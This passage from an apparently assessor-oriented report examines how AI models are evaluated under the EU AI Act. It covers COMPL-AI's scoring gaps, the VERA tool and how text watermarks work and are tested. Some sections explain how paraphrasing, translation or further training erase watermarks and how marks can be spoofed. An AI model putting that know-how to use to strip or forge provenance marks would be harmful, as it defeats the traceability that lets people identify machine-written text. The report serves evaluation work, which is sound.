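Guldimann and colleagues could not run their tests of training data on any of the twelve models because they did not have the data, even for the open-weight models. They entered "N/A" for all twelve. One test rates how toxic the sentences in the data are, and the other checks whether words such as "female" or "Christian" tend to appear in more negative surroundings than others. Both tests produced results when tried on 2,000 samples from the Pile, a public text collection, including an average toxicity of 0.013.

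The same lack of access affected copyright and privacy, but their scores look very different. The researchers substituted material from the Pile. For copyright, they gave each model the beginnings of 1,000 passages from copyrighted books and checked whether it continued them word for word or nearly so. For privacy, they gave it the words "The email address of" with a person's name and checked whether the reply contained the real address. The models scored 0.98 to 1.00 on copyright, and all scored 1.00 on privacy.

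A model that had memorised thousands of addresses from some other source could have passed the privacy test. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge this and describe these benchmarks as largely ineffective. The lack of access to training data affected the results for all three requirements, producing "N/A" in one column and near-perfect scores in the other two. Someone who reads the scores without the notes would conclude that models in 2024 had solved privacy and failed at traceability, when the suite had not properly tested either.

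### How a zero or a gap changes an average

Every score runs from 0 to 1. Guldimann and colleagues averaged the benchmark scores to get a score for each requirement, the requirement scores to get one for each principle, and the principle scores to get an overall score. They used simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements.

Llama 3-70B's score for transparency is the average of four scores, (0.73 + 0.87 + 1.00 + 0) / 4 = 0.65. The zero is for traceability, and without it the average would be 2.60 / 3 = 0.87. Because traceability was fixed at zero, no model could average more than 0.75, so GPT-4 Turbo's 0.71 was close to the maximum, although it looks mediocre.

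Guldimann and colleagues left a test out of the average when they could not run it. Claude 3 Opus had no score for interpretability, so its transparency average is (0.91 + 1.00 + 0) / 3 = 0.64. If they had counted the missing score as a zero, the average would have been 1.91 / 4 = 0.48.

Dropping a missing score has the same effect as replacing it with the average of the remaining scores. For Claude 3 Opus, that means assuming an interpretability score of 0.64. Ten of the eleven models that took the interpretability tests scored higher, so the missing score probably lowered Claude's transparency score. Claude scored just below Llama 3-70B on transparency, although it equalled or beat Llama on every transparency requirement for which both had a score.

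A missing result can also raise a model's score. The capability score includes a test of truthfulness, for which the three closed models have no result and on which the nine open models scored only 0.44 to 0.67. Without that test, Llama 3-70B's capability score would have been 0.76 instead of 0.73. Some of the closed models' other capability results come from their developers' own technical reports, which is another reason not to read much into small differences.

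The treatment of the traceability zero may have changed the winner. A news report carried by Insurance Journal (2024) the day after the launch gave Claude 3 Opus the highest average, 0.89. In the paper, GPT-4 Turbo leads with 0.84 and Claude has 0.82. If the zero is left out, Claude's transparency score rises to about 0.95 and its overall average to 0.89, matching the news report. GPT-4 Turbo's average also rises to 0.89, so Claude's lead would have been too small to show after rounding. The change log of LatticeFlow's public leaderboard, *compl-ai-board*, is consistent with this explanation, since it lists three corrections on launch day for a "bug for 0 values". The explanation is an inference from the arithmetic and the log, and nobody has confirmed it.

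Guldimann and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to rank models. An assessor who has to quote one of these averages should state which scores went into it, though quoting the separate scores is usually better.

### The rebuilt suite and the old leaderboard

The developers have since rebuilt the suite. As of March 2026, the project's code page, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), listed nine requirements with benchmarks. Interpretability still consists of two calibration tests, which draw on the same question collections as before. Traceability, training data, copyright and privacy are no longer on the list. The one new requirement, "Societal Alignment", includes tests of truthfulness.

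The developers describe the update as unfinished and do not explain the omissions. One likely reason is that the tests for the four missing requirements gave every model the same or almost the same result in 2024, and so did not distinguish between models. The timing is unfortunate for traceability, because a provider that introduced a watermark in the summer of 2026 and opened its detector to the public could have earned a real score under the 2024 rules, but the March 2026 list has no place to record it.

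Old and new scores are not comparable, even where a benchmark has kept its name. In some multiple-choice tests, for example, the old suite used the probabilities of the possible answers, while the new one has the model write its answer out. A provider's interpretability score could therefore rise from 0.87 under the old suite to 0.92 under the new one without any change to the model.

The developers also want to cover the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bench-2-CoP* that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks the code focuses on. Measuring those risks would still leave the gap in traceability and explainability, and would not help a bank explain a refused loan.

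The code page advertises a public leaderboard of the latest results, but LatticeFlow last changed those results on 2 December 2024. In September 2025 the board's file list still showed no later change, so the scores are historical.

Later publications have added little on traceability or interpretability. INSAIT and LatticeFlow used COMPL-AI to examine two small DeepSeek models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen 2.5 14B. They reported that the two models resisted attacks poorly, showed more bias than the models they were built on, and scored well on toxicity, but announced nothing about either property. A newer public test, LARA, covers conduct such as unlawful manipulation and misuse of personal data, according to IT Brief UK.

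### VERA and its twelve measurable requirements

In October 2026, Quériaux and colleagues published the most detailed account so far of an institution trying to use the COMPL-AI list. It describes VERA, the BNP Paribas software mentioned earlier. At the bank, engineers run the tests, but managers without a technical background approve the models. An engineer would bring a slide with scores to the meeting, and the managers had no way to see what the scores were based on. With VERA, they can select a model in a web browser, start the tests, click on a score to see the benchmarks and a sample of the model's answers, and export a file that identifies the run.

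Quériaux and colleagues say that current benchmarks can measure twelve of the eighteen requirements, whereas the rebuilt COMPL-AI lists nine. Both counts are correct, because VERA uses the 2024 list and the rebuilt suite omits four of those twelve requirements and adds "Societal Alignment".

For training data, copyright and privacy, however, VERA examines 230 artificial banking documents with errors planted in them, so the scores describe those documents. Every model gets the same privacy score because the test doesn't involve the model. VERA has procedures for the remaining nine, including a statistical test for a watermark and a calibration test. It labels these two "Watermark" and "Calibration", where COMPL-AI uses "Traceability" and "Interpretability". VERA's plainer names are better because a manager who sees a good calibration score is less likely to think anyone has checked whether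 people understand the model.

Quériaux and colleagues then ran VERA on four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They lacked the computing power to test all twelve requirements at the chosen sample size, so they picked five, which did not include the watermark or calibration.

They do show how much a single overall score can hide. VERA combines four scores into a "Trust Factor" out of 100, in which resistance to cyberattacks counts for 35 per cent, toxicity for 25, and privacy and robustness for 20 each. Mistral 7B came first with 67.0 and Qwen2.5 7B last with 58.9. But all four models had the same privacy score, 0.728, for the reason just given. They also had the same robustness score, a perfect 1.000, because the software serving the models did not provide the probabilities needed for the proper test, and VERA used a simpler check instead. These two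 scores could not have differed between the models, yet together they contribute 20 × 0.728 + 20 × 1.000, or about 34.6 points, which is more than half of each model's Trust Factor.

VERA marks the simpler check as a substitute. Quériaux and colleagues added this label after a reviewer at the bank mistook such a score for a regular measurement. They state that none of the four runs was used in a decision to release a model.

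In a small user study, participants answered six questions about a finished evaluation from the raw files, then six similar questions using the VERA dashboard. Fourteen people began and ten finished, nine of them AI researchers. Those ten answered 27 of 60 questions correctly from the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. The median time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant. Everyone used the raw files first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The study provides no evidence about compliance staff, for whom the bank built the tool.

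Seven of ten participants correctly counted the benchmarks that had been carried out when they used the raw files, but only three did with the VERA dashboard. The dashboard groups benchmarks under requirements, which makes the scores easier to read but the number of tests harder to see. This matters for assessing traceability and interpretability because a manager could understand every score correctly without realizing that a requirement was assessed by only one test, or by none.

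### Human review and the missing data on explainability

VERA queues explainability and corrigibility for named reviewers, who judge them against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The software records each outcome as an attestation, so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

This is more honest than an invented score, and it keeps someone answerable for the judgment. It is still unclear how reliable that judgment is. The user study was about reading scores, so it gives no evidence on whether two reviewers using the same rubric would reach the same verdict. A reviewer can judge whether a reason such as "too many job changes" is clear and relevant to a loan, but she can't tell from reading it whether it is true.

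Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, defines explainability as the ability to provide an understandable rationale for an output, "including key factors influencing a prediction or decision". A reviewer can check whether a rationale is understandable by reading it, but the claim that certain factors influenced the output is a claim about cause and effect.

The survey found that the standardised data needed to track explainability over time does not exist. It reports the same for fairness and privacy, even though COMPL-AI has scores for both, so scores from one suite are evidently not enough to track progress. Voluntary reporting does not fill the gap. Almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but Stanford HAI describes their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks as sparse. If a provider advertises its latest model as "more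 explainable" than the last one, there is no common scale for judging the claim, so an assessor should ask what the provider measured and how.

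## Testing whether generated text carries a detectable mark

Several large providers have announced watermarks since the twelve scores of zero in 2024. An assessor can now begin to ask how often a detector finds the mark, how often it wrongly flags human writing, and how much editing the mark survives. The answers depend on how the watermark works.

### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that leaves the model's weights alone and intervenes only when the software picks the next token. A current version, described in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026), has three steps:

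1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and converts them into a number. The number looks random, but the same key and tokens always produce the same one.
2. That number determines a random division of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ (delta), to the model's score for every green token, and then draws the next token as usual.

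The scores are logarithmic, so δ = 2 multiplies a green token's weight in the draw by about 7.4. If "the" and "that" are green after "So long and thanks for", their combined probability rises from 0.41 to 0.84. A different phrase would give different lists, and "the" might be red.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that bans red tokens. It fails where only one continuation makes sense. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but a random division would often put "Obama" on the red list. Under the softer rule, a red "Obama" with a probability of 0.99 would still appear at least 93% of the time.

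Anyone with the key can repeat the first two steps for each token of a finished text and count the green ones. This requires neither the model nor the prompt. The detector then calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where g is the number of green tokens in the text, T is the total number of tokens the detector checks, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A person who writes without the key will hit green tokens by chance about γT times. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far such a count normally strays from its average. So z is the number of standard deviations by which the text exceeds the count expected by chance.

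Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.25) and the detector reports a watermark when z is above 4.

| Text | Tokens (T) | Green by chance (γT) | Green found (g) | z | Watermark reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated answer | 200 | 50 | 90 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Same answer after rewording | 200 | 50 | 65 | 2.4 | No |
| Short generated reply | 25 | 6.25 | 12 | 2.7 | No |

For the first answer, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1, so its 90 green tokens are (90 − 50) / 6.1, or about 6.5, standard deviations above the expected 50. The short reply has a higher share of green tokens, 48 per cent against 45, but the detector misses it because 25 tokens provide too little evidence. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also flag about one in ninety human-written replies of that length, because that many have 12 or more green tokens by chance.

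According to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the detector wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 human-written texts at a threshold of 4. At that rate, it would wrongly flag roughly 300 out of ten million.

The true number is probably higher. The formula assumes that green counts follow a bell curve, but they do so only approximately, and an exact calculation for texts of 200 tokens gives about 600 false alarms instead of 300. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that z-scores produce more false alarms than the theory predicts. Newer detectors often use the exact calculation, but it still treats each token as independent evidence. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a journalist's article that repeats the name thirty times will contain thirty green tokens because of one coincidence. A detector can avoid this by counting each repeated sequence only once.

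Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme by having a small model continue about 500 news passages by 200 tokens each, with half the vocabulary green. The detector found the mark in 98.4 per cent of the continuations at a threshold of 4. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, typically passages the model had memorised and repeated. When the researchers left out the most predictable quarter, the detector found the mark in every remaining text.

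Light editing does little damage to the mark. Suppose all 1,000 tokens in a text are green, and someone who knows the lists changes 200 of them. Each change can turn both that token and the next one red, because it alters the list for the next position, but at least 600 green tokens remain and z is still about 6.3. A thorough paraphrase damages the mark more because it replaces most of the word sequences that determine the lists.

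### Watermarks that keep the average output unchanged

A green-list watermark makes the model use some words more often than it otherwise would. In autumn 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, devised a method that avoids this. Software that runs a language model already needs random numbers, and his method derives them from a secret key and the preceding words. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, Aaronson recalls that OpenAI tested the method but chose not to deploy it, mainly because it feared customers would move to a competitor.

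Lecture notes from MIT (2026) contain a simplified version with only two tokens. Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), and the next word can be "grey", with a probability of 0.6, or "overcast", with 0.4. The key and the preceding words produce a number u between 0 and 1. If u is 0.6 or less, the software writes "grey", and otherwise "overcast". Over many contexts, u is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, so the software still writes "grey" 60 per cent of the time.

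The detector recalculates u and gives the text ln(1/u) points for "grey" or ln(1/(1−u)) points for "overcast". A writer without the key chooses words independently of u and averages 1 point per word. Text generated with the key averages about 1.67 points for a choice like this one, because "grey" appears only when u is fairly low and "overcast" only when it is high. The detector doesn't need the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to calculate the score. Aaronson's full method extends this to the whole vocabulary, with a separate keyed number for every candidate token, as a lecture at UC San Diego explains.

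*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google's SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament. In a three-round version, the software draws eight candidate tokens, possibly with repeats, from the model's probabilities. It uses a key and the last four tokens to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for every round. In each round, the candidates compete in pairs and the one with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random. The final winner becomes the next token in the text.

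If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, and "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" 0 in a one-round tournament, "overcast" wins only when both draws produce it, which happens one time in four. In another context the scores may be reversed or equal, so each word still wins half the time on average. To detect the mark, the software recalculates the scores of the words in the text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text scores higher. Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds, which provide more evidence per token than three.

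Dathathri and colleagues call the setting with two candidates in each match "non-distortionary". Using more candidates makes the mark stronger but the text worse. Even with two, the key favours the same candidates whenever the same words precede a choice, which could cause repetitive loops. The software therefore leaves out the mark if the same four tokens have already occurred in the answer. Separate answers to the same question still vary somewhat less than they would without the watermark.

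Before adopting its SynthID-Text watermark, Google tested it on users of its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02 per cent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions, and their ratings did not differ significantly for grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. In a speed test, the watermark slowed text generation by less than 1 per cent.

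This is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark in a single answer. It doesn't show how well the watermark can be detected, which Google measured separately on smaller models, and rating one answer at a time can't show whether different answers have become more alike. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text for new Claude models, says its internal tests also found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures.

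### How to test a watermark

The assessor first runs the detector on text that does not carry the mark, both human writing and the output of other models, and sets the threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate. Once the threshold is set, the assessor generates marked texts and counts how many the detector finds. A detection rate is uninformative without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged everything would find every marked text.

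*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) provides a usable test design. The researchers generated continuations of 200 tokens and set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1 and 5 per cent. They then tested each threshold on 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts from a run not used to set it, so that no threshold would look good merely because it had been fitted to the test texts.

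The number of texts limits what such a test can establish. If a detector flags none of 500 human texts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent, which would mean 60,000 false alarms among ten million human texts. Confirming a rate of 3 in 100,000 would take well over 100,000 human texts. An assessor with fewer has to rely partly on the theory behind the detector and should report doing so.

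The next stage is to paraphrase or translate the texts and run the detector again. The assessor needs to alter the unmarked texts in the same way, since rewording can change their scores too. According to the 2026 study, its thresholds of 1 and 5 per cent hold only for unaltered English text from the same model, so its detection rates after paraphrase may come with a different rate of false alarms. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) did include reworded human texts. A version of SynthID-Text from an open-source toolkit wrongly flagged 10 of 184, or 5.4 per cent, while two green-list methods flagged none of 237. A student who wrote her own essay and polished it with software could be wrongly flagged in this way.

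Assessors also have to report results separately for each length and type of text, because a single average would mostly reflect how many long texts were in the sample. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) covers books, news and Wikipedia articles at 300, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, and up to eight successive paraphrases of each. That is thorough for prose, but an assessor would have to add replies of 25 or 50 tokens for a customer-service chatbot, and code for a programming assistant.

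### What survives rewording

The broadest comparison that Tamim and Khan discuss is WaterPark, a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues that tested ten watermarks on three models with twelve kinds of alteration. The detector for SynthID-Text found 99.8 per cent of unaltered marked texts but only 49.8 per cent after moderate paraphrasing. After a single paraphrase by ChatGPT, detection fell below 30 per cent for every watermark. Detection also varied by model. Under the same alterations, the detection rate of a green-list watermark was 85.8 per cent on an older model and 33.4 per cent on Llama 3.

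Tamim and Khan's own results look much worse. Their detectors missed 70 to 83 per cent of the unaltered marked texts, and paraphrasing removed almost all the marks they did find. But each method had only 30 original texts, and the 100 per cent removal rate for one green-list method comes from 100 paraphrases of just nine texts. In all 24 misses for SynthID-Text, the detector returned "uncertain". The green-list texts came from a very small model, and the study used the toolkit's SynthID-Text detector and settings, so it cannot show how well Google's own detector works. It does show that a method with excellent published results can fail on ordinary text when someone else sets it up.

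Researchers are trying to make marks that depend less on exact wording. *AliMark* (2026) marks sentences instead of individual tokens, and it outperformed earlier methods on story and web-text continuations and on question answering. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to follow marking instructions in its context. It measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC for its three types of mark was at least 0.99 on unaltered text, 0.87 to 0.90 after one paraphrase, and 0.93 to 0.98 after translation into French and back. Under the heaviest rewriting, the AUC for one type fell to 0.60.

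An AUC of 0.89 is not comparable with a detection rate of 50 per cent. A detector with that AUC might miss most marked texts if its threshold were set so that it falsely flagged only 1 per cent of unmarked texts. An assessor given an AUC should ask the provider for the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate.

There is probably no complete solution. Aaronson expects marks based on meaning to be much harder to remove, but he points to a theoretical result that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark for language models can be foolproof. Stronger marks can also create a risk of spoofing, in which someone imitates the mark in text the model never produced. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes research that found robust watermarks inherently vulnerable to this. For example, an opponent could make a politician's speech look machine-written.

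The same survey describes a trade-off between text quality, the strength of the mark and its robustness, while Aaronson insists that watermarking need not reduce quality at all. Both can be right, because a mark like his uses only the randomness already in the output. It reduces quality little or not at all, but the amount of randomness limits its strength. A stronger mark in the same number of words requires distorting the model's choices.

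### Short replies, facts and code

A watermark can only influence the text where more than one next word is plausible. In Anthropic's example, the next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica", regardless of the key. With the two-token method, if both tokens are equally likely each time, a marked text's score reaches four standard deviations above chance after about 33 tokens on average. If one of them has a probability of 99 per cent each time, that takes about 5,100 tokens.

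Some settings and tasks leave almost nothing to mark. Aaronson notes in his talk *Theory and AI Alignment* that his scheme requires a "temperature" above zero. This setting controls how much randomness the software allows, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Proofreading also leaves little to mark, because nearly all the words come from the person who wrote the text. A translation carries the mark throughout, since the model generates every word.

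Experts disagree about how well code can be watermarked. The 2026 survey calls code and factual answers "fundamentally unwatermarkable". Anthropic says that code generally carries less of a watermark than other text, and that the mark can appear in places such as comments. Aaronson thinks most code leaves plenty of choices open, such as variable names, spacing and how to solve a small problem. His argument is convincing for a program of several hundred lines, but much less so for a ten-line function in a company whose software automatically standardises names and spacing. An assessor can settle the question for a particular product by testing the sort of code its users request.

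According to Dathathri and colleagues, the next word tends to vary less in larger and more advanced models, and training on human preferences can reduce this variation further. The detection rates that Google published in 2024 came from models with 2 to 7 billion weights, so they may be too high for today's far larger models. A provider should therefore repeat the test whenever it replaces the model, even if the watermark stays the same.

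The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the EU's voluntary code for the marking duty, makes an exception for "very short text". It requires a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens, but accepts that detection may be less reliable than for very long text. Many chatbot answers are shorter than 200 tokens, so a provider can follow the code even if nobody can trace its product's typical reply.

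### Open weights, secret keys and incompatible marks

Because people who download an open-weight model control the sampling step, researchers have tried to train the watermark into the weights. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) summarises tests in which such watermarks generally survived shrinking the model, but became harder to detect after users had trained it further or merged it with another. This is a serious weakness because further training is one of the main reasons to download a model. Tests of an open-weight model's watermark should include versions that users have trained further or merged.

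Even when the provider controls sampling, there is a tradeoff in who holds the key. Publishing it lets anyone check a suspicious text, but also lets forgers produce convincing marks. If only the provider has it, the public has to trust the provider's answers. The code lets providers restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts, such as authorities, journalists and researchers, on the grounds that its results could mislead other people.

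A restricted detector can also be hard to evaluate. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that Google's deployed detector gave only a yes or no, so the researchers could not measure how close a text was to the threshold and used the open-source version instead. *VOW* (2026) proposes cryptographic detection that users can verify. This might eventually remove the need to trust the provider, but the basic tests used texts of only about 209 tokens.

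An assessor without a key can still find out whether a model applies a watermark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes statistical tests that look for the traces a watermark leaves across many answers from the same model. The tests clearly detected SynthID-Text on an open model where the researchers had enabled it. They found no sign of it in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which matched Google's statement that it had deployed the watermark only on the Gemini website and app. Such tests can help check a provider's claims, but they cannot determine whether a particular essay came from the model.

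A teacher with a suspicious essay usually doesn't know which model might have written it. Each provider has its own key and possibly its own method, so Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from Gemini. The teacher would have to try one detector after another, and each adds to the risk of a false alarm. If twenty independent detectors each flag 1 per cent of human-written essays, about 18 per cent of honest students would trigger at least one. If each flags 3 in 100,000, that share falls to about 0.06 per cent. A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one provider may therefore be far too high for a shared system.

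The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They may adopt a common way to query different detectors, put a publicly readable sign in the text that indicates which detector to use, run a shared detector, or find a comparable solution. A readable sign would spare the teacher nineteen useless queries, but it must not weaken the watermark.

### The Act's four criteria

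In 2025, Souverain tried to turn the four criteria in Article 50(2) into separate tests. The code, published in June 2026, defines some of those criteria differently.

| Criterion | Souverain's interpretation | The code's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The detector finds the mark with statistical confidence | Error rates are low on unaltered text of various lengths and subjects |
| Robust | Others cannot easily erase or imitate the mark | The mark withstands ordinary changes, such as paraphrase and translation, as well as deliberate removal and tampering |
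| Effective | The model's text remains good and the mark is practical to implement | People can access and understand the detection result |
| Interoperable | Methods are comparable, work in real use and can exchange information | People can detect marks from different providers, whatever the technique |

Souverain and the code differ most on effectiveness. Souverain defines it as text quality because reliability and robustness already covered the other obvious meanings. The code calls for checking whether people understand the detector's results, so Google's field trial would count as evidence of effectiveness under his definition but not under the code's. An assessor should follow the code, since the European Commission has confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Text quality is still worth recording separately, because a provider whose watermark makes its product worse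 has a strong reason to weaken the mark.

Souverain concluded from a review of published research that no existing method met all four criteria. He found trade-offs on three of them. For instance, a green-list watermark that looks back at many preceding tokens is harder to imitate but easier to erase, because changing one word changes the lists for all the tokens that depend on it. He left the fourth criterion, interoperability, out of his comparison for lack of evidence, so in this assessment it counts as "not measured" rather than failed.

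The code requires providers to test their marking before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards. A downstream provider may rely on tests by the company that supplied the model. But the code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate, and providers may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. One provider could test 1,500-token essays and another 250-token emails, and both could report "high reliability". Their detection rates would mean little without the text length, the type of text and the false-alarm rate.

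The hardest judgment is whether a watermark is robust enough if a detector finds it in only half of paraphrased texts. The law requires only what is technically feasible, and in 2025 few methods did better. If sentence-level marks prove to work in large commercial products, the same 50 per cent detection rate could become inadequate. An assessor therefore has to date the finding and name the alternatives available at the time.

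## How providers mark text since 2026, and who can check it

Claude 3 Opus was one of the twelve models that scored zero for traceability in 2024, because Anthropic offered no watermark to test. Anthropic now lists the same model, as Claude Opus 3, among those whose text carries a watermark. Assessors can therefore no longer give a zero by default, and have to find out what each provider marks and who can check it.

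### What the providers say they mark

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the widest coverage. In early December 2026 its table listed nineteen models with text watermarks. The mark applies in the Claude apps, in the programming tool Claude Code, through the API, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It applies worldwide because Anthropic, as it explained in August, did not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region.

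Text from six of the older models, including Claude Opus 3, may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes sampling settings such as the temperature. Developers often lower the temperature to get more consistent answers, so an assessor should ask which settings a product uses.

OpenAI took longer to start marking text. In July 2026, it promised in *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe* to extend its marking to text, but its customer guidance in September still mentioned only images and audio. On 5 October, it announced textGrain, a text watermark. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI planned to introduce it over the following weeks in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex for "eligible" users in the EU. OpenAI did not explain what makes a user or an output eligible. A month later, the Japanese company Timewell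 (2026) rechecked its own article on the subject and could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

API customers anywhere can turn on textGrain for some OpenAI models, but it is off by default. The software company that drafts refusal letters for the bank would have to turn it on if it built on one of those models, whereas a current Claude model would mark the letters automatically. Article 50(2) makes the company responsible for marking its own system's output, so it could breach the article by overlooking this setting.

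Google has marked text longer than any other provider. ETH Zurich's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* notes that SynthID-Text runs in the Gemini app and website, and Information Age reported in August that Google marks most of the text it generates. Text from the API may be unmarked, since earlier outside tests found no mark in the API output of one Gemini model.

Google has also released SynthID-Text as open-source software for developers. It publishes the weights of its Gemma models, and anyone who runs a copy decides whether to use the watermark. Meta and Mistral, which also release model weights, have promised to follow the EU's code on marking, but an assessor cannot tell from that promise which of their models mark their text or how the marking works.

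| Company | Marked by default | Marked only if someone turns it on | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Text from the listed Claude models, in apps and API, worldwide | Nothing | A version of SynthID-Text |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex, for eligible users in the EU | API output from some models, worldwide | textGrain |
| Google | Gemini app and website | Models that developers run themselves, such as Gemma | SynthID-Text |

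In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the blogger Sean Goedecke (2026) predicted that Anthropic and OpenAI would hide special characters in their text, which a simple program could strip out. Both companies say they add no such characters and mark text only through their models' choice of words.

### What the code of practice asks for

Six independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice over three rounds of consultation, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Section 1 covers marking by providers, and Section 2 covers deployers, who must visibly label deepfakes and some published text. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, 103 for Section 1 and 219 for Section 2, so 56 signed both. Many of them, such as Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council, are not known for developing AI.

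Six companies developed the twelve models that scored zero in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral have signed Section 1. Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and 01.AI (which makes Yi) have not, and neither has DeepSeek. These three companies must still mark text from any system they offer in the EU, but they may choose another way to comply.

Lawyers and officials give different accounts of the benefit of signing the code. Verfassungsblog (2026) expected signatories that follow the code to be presumed compliant once the Commission had approved it. In *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code. Either way, a signature alone is not evidence about a particular product.

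The code's drafters wrote in their second draft that "No single active marking technique suffices", as the newsletter writer mvidmar reports, and they called for several layers of marking. One layer is the watermark, and another is metadata, such as the signed note that Anthropic adds to supported files under an industry standard called C2PA.

The draft's remaining layer was central logging or fingerprinting. The provider would keep a record of the text it generated, or a short code calculated from that text, and compare suspicious texts with it. This could identify an exact copy of a ten-word reply or a short program, which a watermark can't do. However, it requires the provider to retain information about its users' conversations, and it may fail once someone edits the text.

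*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Euractiv report on the final code's 200-token threshold for watermarks. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers.

### Open models and many hosts

The Act exempts much open-source software, but not from Article 50. Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* therefore calls it the most relevant article for the foundation's contributors. The provider of a system must mark its output, so a developer that only publishes weights may not have to, but a company that offers a chatbot running on those weights does. Model developers can voluntarily sign Section 1 to help these companies comply.

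*AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) describes what could happen if a hundred companies offered the same DeepSeek model and each marked its output with its own key. To check a post, a reader would have to query a hundred detectors, and the risk of a false alarm would grow with each one. The code's shared detection arrangements, due by February 2027, will solve this only if companies that host such models take part.

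Kovalchuk (2026) points out in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the Act has almost no practical reach over a malicious person who runs a modified open-weight model privately. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a human wrote a text, especially if someone had a reason to hide its origin.

### Proofread emails and unlabelled articles

Stan (2026) observes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's mark can end up in an email that the model only proofread, while a newspaper can publish an unlabelled article written entirely by AI. Both are possible because Article 50 of the Act contains two separate duties.

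The Act requires providers to add a machine-readable mark to generated text, but makes an exception for minor editorial help. Anthropic also marks text that has had only this kind of help, which the Act does not forbid, but the mark is often too faint to detect.

The deployer must add any visible label, and for text this duty covers only publications on matters of public interest. A newspaper can omit the label if a person has reviewed the article and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The article may still contain the provider's watermark, which readers won't see.

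The Commission's final guidelines on Article 50, issued in the summer of 2026, leave much of the work to the organisations concerned. Silicon Canals concludes from them that deployers should document any reliance on human review, and that publishers must distinguish real editorial responsibility from a cosmetic approval step. An assessor could ask a newspaper for drafts showing an editor's changes. An editor who approved forty articles in ten minutes probably didn't review them meaningfully.

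The same news site suggests that buyers ask whether a vendor's marks stay in exported content. For example, the bank's software might generate a letter with a signed note in the file and then save it as plain text, which would remove the note but leave the watermark.

### Who could check a text after 2 December

The transition period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. That day, in the EUobserver article *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, Byrne (2026) found that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, who devised a text watermark while at OpenAI, told EUobserver that he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

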